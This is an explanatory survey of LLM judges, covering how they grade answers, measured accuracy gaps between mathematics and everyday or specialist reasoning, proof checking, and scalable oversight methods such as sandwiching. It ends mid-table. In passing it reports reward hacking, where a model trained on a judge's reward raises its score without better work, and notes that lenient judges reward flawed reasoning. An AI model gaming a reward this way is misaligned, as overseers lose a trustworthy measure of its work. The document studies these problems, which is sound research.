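# LLM judges on mathematics and on open-ended reasoning: the accuracy gap, its causes and its meaning for scalable oversight

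## What is an LLM judge, and when can an answer be checked?

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses the work of a language model, called the generator, which is usually a different model. Given a question and an answer, the judge outputs a verdict on whether the answer is correct, a comparison with another answer, or a score such as seven out of ten. Developers began using LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive and no simple program can grade an essay. Papers also call the judge a verifier, grader or critic.

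How far we can trust an LLM judge's opinion depends on the kind of answer it is judging. When a mathematics problem ends in a single number, anyone who has that number can tell whether the judge was right, but there is no such number for an argument about whether a voting system is fair. Researchers have measured a gap in judges' accuracy between mathematics and reasoning in ordinary language, but the figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the judge was shown and who knew the correct answer.

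### What the judge receives and returns

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges and described three ways to set them up. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a known correct solution, which can be combined with either of the other formats.

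The judge's instructions are written in ordinary prose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for a rating from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning given before the number. When the task is to decide whether an answer is correct, the judge in many studies gives only a yes or a no. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the judges read a problem and a proposed solution, wrote out their checking step by step, and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

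The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of generators, from 45 for ten generators to 4,950 for a hundred. Pairwise comparison also doesn't establish whether either answer is right, since a judge can prefer one of two proofs when both are wrong. Scores avoid both problems, but they tend to shift when a different model is the judge.

A prompted judge also differs from a reward model, a network trained on examples of human or machine preferences to give an answer a single score. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a reward model usually gives no explanation and its criteria come from its training data, whereas anyone can change a prompted judge's criteria by rewriting the prompt. But a prompted judge's verdict may also change with the wording, the order of the answers or chance.

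Judging set-ups also differ in whether the judge sees a correct answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) defines a reference-free judge as a language model that receives the question and the candidate answer but no reference answer. In an early test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. With the default prompt, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. This fell to 6 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. Twenty judgments by a model from 2023 are not enough to draw conclusions about the judges of late 2026, but they show why a figure for judge accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the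 set-up.

### Evaluation and reward

Judges have two main uses. The older one is evaluation, in which a judge grades the answers of several models so that people can rank the models. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. This agreement does not establish that the preferred answer is true.

The second use is to provide rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer is given a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The result therefore depends on where the scores come from.

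For some tasks a program can supply the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, named training on such rewards "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). A checking function replaces the reward model, giving a fixed reward for a correct answer (10 in *Tulu 3*) and zero otherwise. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known final answers and half instructions whose constraints a program could test.

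*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes the same idea at larger scale. The model puts its final answer in a box, where a rule can find it and compare it with the key. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek had no such rule for general requests, so it used a judge. Its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of answers four times, in random order, and the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner became training data for a reward model. DeepSeek used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage because it had found that training longer with it may lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the work does not improve.

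Other projects put the judge in the training loop. In one of the set-ups in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), a frozen copy of the model Qwen3.5-9B reads the question and the proposed answer and judges whether the answer is correct. "Yes" earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, and no ground truth is used. In a more elaborate version, the judge scores each criterion in a rubric, a written list of criteria, and a formula combines the scores into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this extends training to open-ended tasks but makes the result depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

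A reward must also separate good answers from bad ones. DeepSeek's method samples 16 answers to each question and calculates how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average. A judge that gives all 16 the same score therefore provides no training signal, even if the score is reasonable. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) counts such ties when it compares judges. It uses some judges to supply the training reward and a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, only to evaluate the finished models.

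### Counting a judge's errors

A judge that answers yes or no can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, so measuring both errors takes two rates. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Some papers instead report the true negative rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, which is one minus the false positive rate.

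Suppose a generator produces 100 answers to hard problems, of which 20 are correct and 80 are wrong. One judge does some checking, and another rejects every answer without reading it.

| | Accepts, of 20 correct | Accepts, of 80 wrong | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that checks | 18 | 24 | 74% | 80% |
| Judge that rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 50% |

Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and the useless judge scores higher on it than the judge that checks. Most of the answers are wrong, so plain accuracy mostly measures how a judge treats wrong answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. For the judge that checks, these are 90% and 70%, so its balanced accuracy is 80%. A judge that always gives the same verdict gets exactly 50%, and one that flips a coin gets 50% on average.

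*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem in practice by comparing two judges at Meta on 1,000 examples, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the rest; the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). Pairwise comparison mostly avoids this problem because its two possible verdicts are about equally common.

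Collot and colleagues also work out what a judge's errors do to an evaluation. If a share *x* of the answers is correct, the judge will report

reported share = TPR · *x* + FPR · (1 − *x*),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the example above that is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42, so the judge reports 42% correct when the truth is 20%. A real difference between two generators shrinks by the factor TPR − FPR, here 0.6, so a lead of ten points looks like a lead of six. The ranking survives, provided that the judge's error rates are the same for both generators.

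If this judge supplied the rewards in training, more than half of them would go to wrong answers, because 24 of the 42 answers it accepts are wrong. This would happen even though its balanced accuracy is 80%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the two kinds of error do different damage. A false negative only withholds a reward from a good answer, whereas a false positive teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Balanced accuracy weighs both errors equally, so the false positive rate is worth checking separately when a judge supplies rewards.

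### Four levels of checkability

To calculate any of these rates, somebody has to know which answers are correct. Dividing tasks into four levels is more useful here than the common split into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify", which *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. The levels differ in where the truth can be found and who has access to it.

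At the first level, the judge is given the reference answer. For example, Zheng and colleagues' test set includes the question "If *f*(*x*) = 4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14, what is *f*(2)?" The reference answer is 0, so the judge only has to check whether the candidate's answer is also 0. The remaining difficulty is recognizing the same answer in a different form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. This level also includes questions outside mathematics. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) supplies a reference answer for each of its legal questions and finds that showing it to the judge significantly improves the judging. The paper's explanation is that statutes and precedents often determine the answer.

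At the second level, an answer key exists but the judge does not see it. The question about *f*(2) is the same and the candidate answer is 4, but the judge has to work out the value or go by how plausible the solution looks. The researcher keeps the key and can count the judge's errors exactly. This setup imitates real use, because people who have the key rarely need a judge.

The phrase "natural language reasoning" can mislead, because in many papers it refers to multiple-choice logic questions. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, it covers 901 multiple-choice problems from ReClor (the logic of short passages), FOLIO (formal logic in everyday sentences) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). These are second-level tasks, and a response counts as correct if its final choice matches the key, even if its argument is bad. The results are therefore some evidence of how well judges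 assess answers to verbal questions, but much weaker evidence of how well they assess arguments.

At the third level, correctness depends on the steps, and experts can determine whether they are valid. A student who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both sixes has the right answer but no valid argument, so checking the work against an answer key would miss the error. Proofs are the main example. A reference solution helps the judge less here than at the first level, because a valid proof may take a different route. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge gets a rubric and a reference answer but still has to decide whether a student's reasoning is valid, which intermediate steps are missing and how much partial credit the work deserves.

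At the fourth level, experts themselves disagree. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls a question "conceptual" if it has no accessible ground truth and no accepted method of finding it, but argument can still make progress on it. One example is whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. People rated arguments about such questions because this is less contentious than rating conclusions. For instance, a rater can see that the objection that utilitarianism breaks down when utilities are infinite has little force against someone who defends it only for finite cases, without deciding whether utilitarianism is correct.

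Some disagreement remains. Four raters scored the strength of a critique of approval voting, a system in which voters may support as many candidates as they like, at 0.55, 0.63, 0.67 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a case like this, we can compute the distance between the judge's rating and the experts' ratings, but not a false positive rate. Noise in the experts' ratings also limits how well a judge can score. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a judge with the best possible ratings would score about 85 out of 100 on its test.

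A single piece of work can raise questions at several levels. For example, a proof can settle whether a set of voting axioms is contradictory, but whether those axioms capture what people mean by fairness is a conceptual question.

### The claim that checking is easier than producing

Much of the hope for LLM judges rests on the idea that a judge can check work it couldn't do itself. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gave this idea its current name, "asymmetry of verification", which means that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A completed sudoku can be checked almost instantly, even if it took a long time to fill in. Similarly, any visitor can tell whether a large website works, though a team of engineers may need years to build it.

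Wei allows for exceptions to this. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and a new diet that somebody invents in a sentence may take years to test. People can also make checking easier by preparing in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to check a competition problem, and good test cases do the same for code. The judge has such aids at the first level of checkability but not at the second.

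Wei concludes from this that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls "verifier's law". He lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. Mathematics with an answer key has the first four. Disputed philosophical questions lack the first, and without it the others are hard to make sense of. The law does not establish whether a language model is better at checking than at solving.

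### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully check unaided. Amodei and colleagues framed it in 2016 as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight in training, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes ability, because the systems may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills that a task requires. The first definition concerns a shortage of time and the second a shortage of skill, and LLM judges might help with both.

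Human reviewers are already short of time. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and argue that there may be too much output for humans to review long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

The shortage of skill is hard to study, because an experimenter who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones cannot tell whether the supervision worked. Bowman and colleagues get around this with "sandwiching", an idea from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The experimenter picks a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result at the end. In a simplified first trial,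 an existing answer key replaced the experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions and questions about a long story that they had no time to read in full. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

Tests of LLM judges use the same method, but replace the ordinary people with a weaker model that can't see the answer key or consult the expert grader. This works at the second and third levels of checkability, where someone knows the correct answer, but at the fourth level the experts who would grade the result disagree with each other.

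## How large is the gap on questions with a known answer?

LLM judges are more accurate on mathematics than on other subjects in most benchmarks that use an answer key to make the comparison. But the gap ranges from zero to more than 40 percentage points, and much of the variation comes from what the judge could see and which subject the researchers compared with mathematics.

### Logic puzzles

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The questions came from existing tests with answer keys, which the judges never saw. They included 154 college-level exam questions in subjects such as chemistry and law (the "knowledge" category), 98 logic puzzles and similar problems ("reasoning"), 56 competition mathematics problems and 42 programming problems. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, answered each question several times, and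 Tan and colleagues kept the questions on which it gave both right and wrong answers. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, a judge can't easily pick the right one by its style.

To control for answer order, each judge read every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. It scored a point if it picked the right answer both times, or picked it once and called a tie the other time. A judge that guesses at random each time scores 25% under this rule. One that always picks the longer answer, or follows some other habit unrelated to correctness, scores about 50%. A score between 25% and 50% is therefore consistent with guessing and doesn't mean the judge prefers wrong answers.

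The table gives category scores in percent. In the first four rows, the prompt told the judge to solve the problem before comparing the answers. The last three rows come from *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which used the same pairs with a prompt that asked only for a comparison and an explanation.

| Judge | Prompt | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
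| GPT-4o | Solve first | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Solve first | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Solve first | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Solve first | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | Compare only | 50.7 | 46.9 | 57.1 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Compare only | 71.4 | 73.5 | 89.3 | 71.4 |
| o1 | Compare only | 78.6 | 82.7 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

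With the solve-first prompt, GPT-4o did 21 points better on mathematics than on the reasoning problems. This figure is very rough because there were so few pairs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 36 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the same year, did no better on mathematics than on the reasoning problems. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, did slightly better on the reasoning problems. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

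It isn't surprising that this gap closed, because the puzzles, like the mathematics problems, are solved by deduction, even though their clues are in English. Both sets come from *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024). In one example puzzle, three people stand in a line and the clues concern their food, nationality and hobby (the person who likes garlic is on the far left, and so on). The knowledge questions are different, because deduction can't supply a fact about law that the model never learned, and o3-mini scored 20 points lower on them than on mathematics.

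Tests can settle whether code works, yet GPT-4o judged code only a little better than logic puzzles, so programming doesn't fit a simple division between checkable and uncheckable subjects. Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 74% of the programming problems but judged only 60% of the pairs correctly, whereas in mathematics it solved 59% and judged 75% correctly. The other three models showed the same reversal. Tests that only the researcher can run don't help a judge that only reads the code.

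The prompt can also create or remove a gap. With the compare-only prompt that Xu and colleagues used, GPT-4o scored 57% on mathematics instead of 75%, and its mathematics score was 10 points above its reasoning score instead of 21. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics score went from 2 points below its reasoning score to 16 points above it. The samples are small, so the exact changes don't mean much, but they are about as large as the differences between subjects.

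### Everyday and specialist questions

Xu and colleagues thought that JudgeBench covered too few kinds of reasoning, so they built a larger benchmark, ReasoningJudgeBench, by the same method. GPT-4o answered each question 20 times, and from each mixed set they kept the right and the wrong answer that were closest in length. (A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied some of the mathematics answers.)

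This gave 1,483 pairs in four groups. Most of the 260 mathematics pairs come from olympiad problems. The 598 "multi-hop" pairs need several steps of inference. About half of these are reading-comprehension questions from professional exams, and about a quarter are formal expressions built from "and", "or" and "not". The 300 domain-specific pairs come from a test that spans 285 graduate disciplines. The 325 "everyday" pairs cover cause and effect, common sense, ambiguous pronouns and word order. Judges again had to be right in both orders.

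| Judge | Mathematics | Multi-hop | Domain-specific | Everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.1 | 48.7 | 30.7 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 51.3 | 39.3 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.5 | 68.4 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.2 | 65.1 | 41.7 | 40.0 |
| o4-mini | 89.6 | 74.9 | 59.3 | 52.3 |
| o1 | 90.4 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 58.2 |

The best judge, o1, scored 32 points higher on mathematics than on everyday questions, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that judging complex reasoning in natural language, as opposed to mathematics, is still an open problem.

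The older judges fit this conclusion less well. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 11 points lower on mathematics than on multi-hop questions, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 also scored lower on mathematics. GPT-4o scored only 3 points higher on mathematics than on multi-hop questions. Between GPT-4o and o1, scores rose by 36 points on mathematics and by about 26 on each of the other three groups. So the gap widened here as models improved, while on JudgeBench's logic puzzles it closed. This is probably because the puzzles require the same kind of deduction as mathematics, and most everyday questions don't.

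Two of the pairs suggest another reason why the groups may not be comparable. One asks for the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97, where the numerals stand for *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. The right answer is 70, from *b* = 21 and *b* = 49, but the wrong response found only 21. A judge can confirm that it missed a base by trying 49, since 49 + 7 = 56 and 9 × 49 + 7 = 448, which is 8 × 56.

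The other pair concerns two friends traveling in Europe, one of whom suggests going to London to visit his uncle. The passage continues, "He has not seen members of his family for a while." According to the key, "he" is ambiguous. The response marked wrong takes "he" to be one of the friends, which is probably how most people would read it. No calculation can settle which reading is right. A judge that prefers the "wrong" response may understand English well, so some of the 42% of everyday pairs that o1 missed could be due to errors in the key, though it isn't clear how many.

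Xu and colleagues also trained a small judge model called J4R. They trained it on about 10,000 pairs of answers from a mathematics set and a set of logical reading questions, rewarding each correct choice. Their main aim was to stop the order of the answers from affecting the verdict. For each pair, the judge produced 32 verdicts, 16 for each order. Xu and colleagues compared each verdict's reward with the average for its own order, as the standard method does, and also with the average over all 32. If the judge usually succeeds in one order and fails in the other, the second comparison gives extra reinforcement to its rare successes in the failing order.

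This worked fairly well. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the judge picked the same answer in both orders 81% of the time, up from 67% for the model it started from. Its accuracy rose by 11 points on mathematics and 9 on multi-hop questions, but by only 4 on domain-specific and everyday questions. The larger gains came on the kinds of question in the training data, so its accuracy on mathematics moved further ahead of its accuracy on everyday questions.

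### Matching a reference answer

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, June 2026) reports a larger gap, based on tests of 16 small judges on eight sets of questions. The judges were open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two "student" models answered 32,412 questions each, so each judge gave 64,824 verdicts. The top judges scored 92–97% on mathematics but 76–80% on HellaSwag, where the student chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. Qwen2.5-7B scored 97.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 55.35% on HellaSwag.

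These judges saw the reference answer and were instructed to look only at the student's final answer and ignore the reasoning. On HellaSwag, this meant checking whether the student had chosen the same option as the key. The scores measure how reliably small models can do this matching, so they are not evidence of how well models judge reasoning in mathematics or any other subject.

The 42-point gap is misleading even as a measure of matching. Qwen2.5-7B's HellaSwag score comes from a setting that allowed it only 10 tokens (words or parts of words) for its verdict. With up to 8,192 tokens, it scored 75.69%, which cuts the gap to 22 points. The scores are also plain accuracy, so they depend on how often the students were right, which was about 89% of the time on GSM8K and 61% on HellaSwag. A judge that accepted every answer would therefore show a gap of 28 points, and it would score higher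 on HellaSwag than Qwen2.5-7B did with 10 tokens.

Students' accuracy doesn't explain the top judges' results, however. Students were right about as often on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, as on HellaSwag, but the top judges did far better on MATH. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the common sense that HellaSwag requires, though common sense shouldn't matter much when the judge has the answer key. When allowed to reason, the six best judges also scored 93–95% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test about what pronouns refer to, which is about the same as their scores on MATH.

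On HellaSwag, the same six judges all scored between 79.2% and 79.7%, although they range from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. On two science sets, one easy and one meant to be harder, they all scored between 87% and 89%. This agreement suggests that something outside the judges limited their scores. A program set the ground truth by extracting the student's chosen letter and comparing it with the key. If the program sometimes extracted the wrong letter, even a perfect judge would appear to make mistakes. This is only a guess, but it explains the scores better than a lack of common sense in the judges.

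SLMJury also tested whether judges that are good at yes-or-no verdicts are good at open-ended scoring. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the best yes-or-no judge, at 89.55%, but ranked ninth when the judges rated 80 conversations from 1 to 5. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same model with extra training in reasoning, ranked first. The two skills seem to differ, though Phi-4's ninth place probably exaggerates the difference. The conversations had no ground truth, so the ranking measures how closely each judge agreed with two much larger models. Phi-4 ranked first on 1,600 news summaries that people had rated.

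### Errors on hard mathematics

*JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the same small models on MATH without showing them the reference answers. Each judge saw one answer at a time, and about half of the answers were wrong. Qwen3-14B, which scored 94% on MATH in SLMJury, scored between 67% and 71% here, depending on the topic. In algebra it accepted nearly every correct answer, but also about two thirds of the wrong ones. The best judge, the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 78% in algebra and about 90% in number theory and in counting and probability. Qwen3-14B's drop of roughly 25 points is only a rough measure of how much the reference helps, because the two studies used different answers and settings.

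Larger models had trouble with harder problems. In 2024, White and colleagues ran a small experiment with logic puzzles and problems from the AMC and AIME, two American high-school mathematics competitions. For both, they found evidence that a model that struggles to answer a hard question also struggles to tell whether someone else's answer is right, although they describe the results as "not definitive". This was one of their reasons for scoring LiveBench against answer keys instead of using LLM judges.

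*Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, January 2026) showed that a reference answer doesn't remove all the difficulty of grading. The study used Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems published with its own trained judge, Omni-Judge. Removing proofs, estimation tasks and problems with missing images left 4,181 problems with exact answers. Five leading models of the time attempted them, and Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini graded the solutions with access to the reference answers.

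The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that, leaving aside errors in the dataset, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them. It usually failed to tell whether two expressions were equal. In one hard case, the judge had to recognize that *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number, equals the sum of min(*n* + 1 − *i*, 2*i* − 1) for *i* from 1 to *n*.

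The 96.4% is a share of the disagreements, not of all verdicts. The 338 disagreements are 8% of GPT-5's answers, so Omni-Judge probably misjudged about 7% of the answers, plus any on which both judges were wrong. It marked some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, so GPT-5's total score was almost the same under either judge, at 83.5% and 84.5%. The choice of judge changed other models' scores more. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.4% with Omni-Judge and 89.9% with GPT-5 mini, which moved it into first place. For all five models, the judges disagreed most on the hardest quarter of the problems.

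In 14 of the 100 disagreements, the mathematicians found a faulty reference answer or a badly posed problem. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer listed four pairs, but (9, 2) also works, since 9 · 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer, and GPT-5 mini rejected it because it didn't match the reference answer.

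These results weaken the idea that judges are reliable on mathematics, but most of the failures came from small or older judges. When Ballon and colleagues excluded the dataset errors, GPT-5 mini was at fault in only 3 of the 84 remaining disagreements.

### What remains after the confounds

Access to the reference answer makes the biggest difference to a judge's accuracy. It appears to raise Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MATH by about 25 points, which is more than many of the gaps between subjects. SLMJury's figures come from judges that had the reference answer, so they shouldn't be compared with those from JudgeBench or ReasoningJudgeBench, whose judges worked without it. SLMJury's 42-point gap, the largest of all, therefore doesn't show how well judges assess reasoning.

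The age of the judge matters almost as much. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 21 points higher on mathematics than on logic puzzles, but less than a year later o3-mini had no such lead. The newest judges with scores in every category of ReasoningJudgeBench date from April 2025. Models of late 2026 are much stronger, and these benchmarks don't show whether the gap on everyday and specialist questions has changed since then.

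The way of scoring pairs makes gaps look larger. Suppose a judge knows which answer is right on a share *k* of the pairs and flips a coin at each reading of the others. Then

accuracy on a single reading = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2,

accuracy when both readings must be right = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

If *k* differs between two subjects, the gap in accuracy is half that difference on a single reading and three quarters of it when both readings must be right. Requiring both readings to be right thus makes the gap 1.5 times as large. On this assumption, o1's 32-point gap between mathematics and everyday questions would be about 21 points on a single reading. If o1 always made the same choice in both orders, the gap would still be 32 points. It did so on 88% of all pairs, so the single-reading gap is probably between 21 and 32 points.

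When a judge grades one answer at a time, its plain accuracy depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Comparing subjects therefore requires either an equal mix in each, as Bi and colleagues had on MATH, or balanced accuracy.

When questions have fewer answer options, more of the correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a generator can solve 40% of the questions and guesses the rest. With two options, it gets 70% right, and about 43% of its correct answers are luck. With ten options, about 13% are luck, and when the generator has to supply a number, almost none are. A lucky answer may come with an argument no better than the one for the wrong answer it is paired with. Even a careful judge then can't tell which answer is right unless it can solve the question itself. Most mathematics problems in ReasoningJudgeBench ask for a value, whereas many of the other questions are multiple choice,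 so lucky guesses may explain some of the gap.

Difficulty is the hardest confound to control for. Harder questions tend to lower judges' accuracy in every subject, and on some hard logic questions judges do worse than chance. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain GPT-4o's gap on JudgeBench, because it solved 59% of the mathematics problems and 53% of the reasoning problems, but its judging accuracy was 75% on mathematics and 54% on reasoning. ReasoningJudgeBench has no such check for o1. Its pairs come from questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the groups are roughly comparable in difficulty for GPT-4o, but o1 may be able to solve nearly all of the mathematics questions and far fewer of the specialist ones.

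The remaining gap depends on which subject is compared with mathematics. For the best judges, no clear gap remains between mathematics and logic puzzles. The ReasoningJudgeBench results are stronger evidence of a gap, because o1 judged all four groups of questions in the same format and without a reference. After allowing for the scoring rule, o1 was about 9 to 13 points better on mathematics than on multi-hop questions, 17 to 25 points better than on specialist questions, and 21 to 32 points better than on everyday ones. Difficulty, lucky guesses and doubtful answer keys could explain part of these differences, and possibly all of the smallest. A real gap on specialist and everyday questions still seems likely, at least for the judges of early 2025, but only when they choose between two final answers.

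## How well do judges check mathematical proofs?

The advantage LLM judges have in mathematics over open-ended reasoning comes from tests where they compare or check final answers. This may be because models are better at mathematics than at other subjects, or because a final answer is easier to judge than an argument. Proofs help separate these explanations because they are mathematics but have to be judged as arguments. If the subject alone explained the advantage, judges should do nearly as well on proofs as on final answers.

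### Right answers with bad reasoning

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, compared the two tasks on the same problems. Their benchmark, IneqMath, consists of olympiad-level inequality problems rewritten so that each ends in a short answer. One problem asks for the largest constant *C* such that

√(*a*² + (1 − *b*)²) + √(*b*² + (1 − *c*)²) + √(*c*² + (1 − *a*)²) ≥ *C*

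for all real numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. The answer is 3√2/2. A solver can guess it by setting all three variables to 1/2, which makes the left side exactly 3√2/2. But one example can't rule out that other values give something smaller, so a solution that stops there has the right answer and no proof.

One judge, GPT-4o mini, checked only whether the final answer was equivalent to the reference answer, and its accuracy against human labels was 1.00. Another judge read the whole solution and decided whether both the answer and the reasoning were right. Sheng and colleagues describe its agreement with humans on 80 labeled solutions as "poor". Both judges worked on the same math problems, so the subject can't explain the difference. But the final-answer judge had a much easier job, since it only had to recognize the same number in a different form.

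Sheng and colleagues then divided the reasoning check among four judges, each of which looked for one kind of flaw. The judge that looked for conclusions drawn from a few examples was right 91% of the time, and the judges for logical gaps and improper rounding were each right 96% of the time. The arithmetic judge was right only 71% of the time, although it turned the calculations into Python code and ran them. The published figures imply that its balanced accuracy was about 65%. Overall, the four judges still did much better than the single judge. The single judge's prompt covered the same four kinds of flaw, so the gain probably didn't come from telling the judges what to look for. Some of it may have come from the models, which Sheng and colleagues chose separately for each of the four judges.

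OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer to 62.5% of the 200 test problems, but only 8% of its solutions passed all five judges. The 8% figure may be too low, because a single judge's false alarm is enough to reject a sound solution. If four judges each wrongly flag 5% of sound solutions, independently of one another, together they reject 19% of them.

Human graders have found a similar but less extreme pattern. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems with known answers. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those came with sound reasoning. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems did. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores solutions by whether the answer matches. As a test of the reasoning, that check accepts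 59 of the 88 unsound solutions, a false positive rate of 67%.

Checking a proof step by step doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had a judge check each step separately and accept the proof only if every step passed. The proofs it accepted were more often correct, but it rejected so many correct ones that its overall accuracy fell. *LemmaBench* (2026), a test on research-level lemmas, reports that a step-by-step judge tends to reject proofs for imprecisions that people would consider insignificant.

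Guo and colleagues got better results when judges checked steps one at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score rose from 75.9 to 83.4. F1 combines the share of flawed solutions that a judge catches with the share of its rejections that are right. But it does not count sound solutions that the judge accepts, so it favors strict judges when most solutions are flawed. Sheng and colleagues divided the checking by type of flaw instead of by step, which may be why their judges became more accurate and not just stricter.

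### Weak judges accept almost every step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error on harder material. They took 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them requiring a proof or another open-ended response, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in numbered steps. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Any step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. The judges saw the problem and the solution but no reference.

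The table shows the share of steps and of whole solutions that some of the 29 judges accepted, in percent.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 21.3 | 85.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 21.4 | 81.0 | 9.5 |
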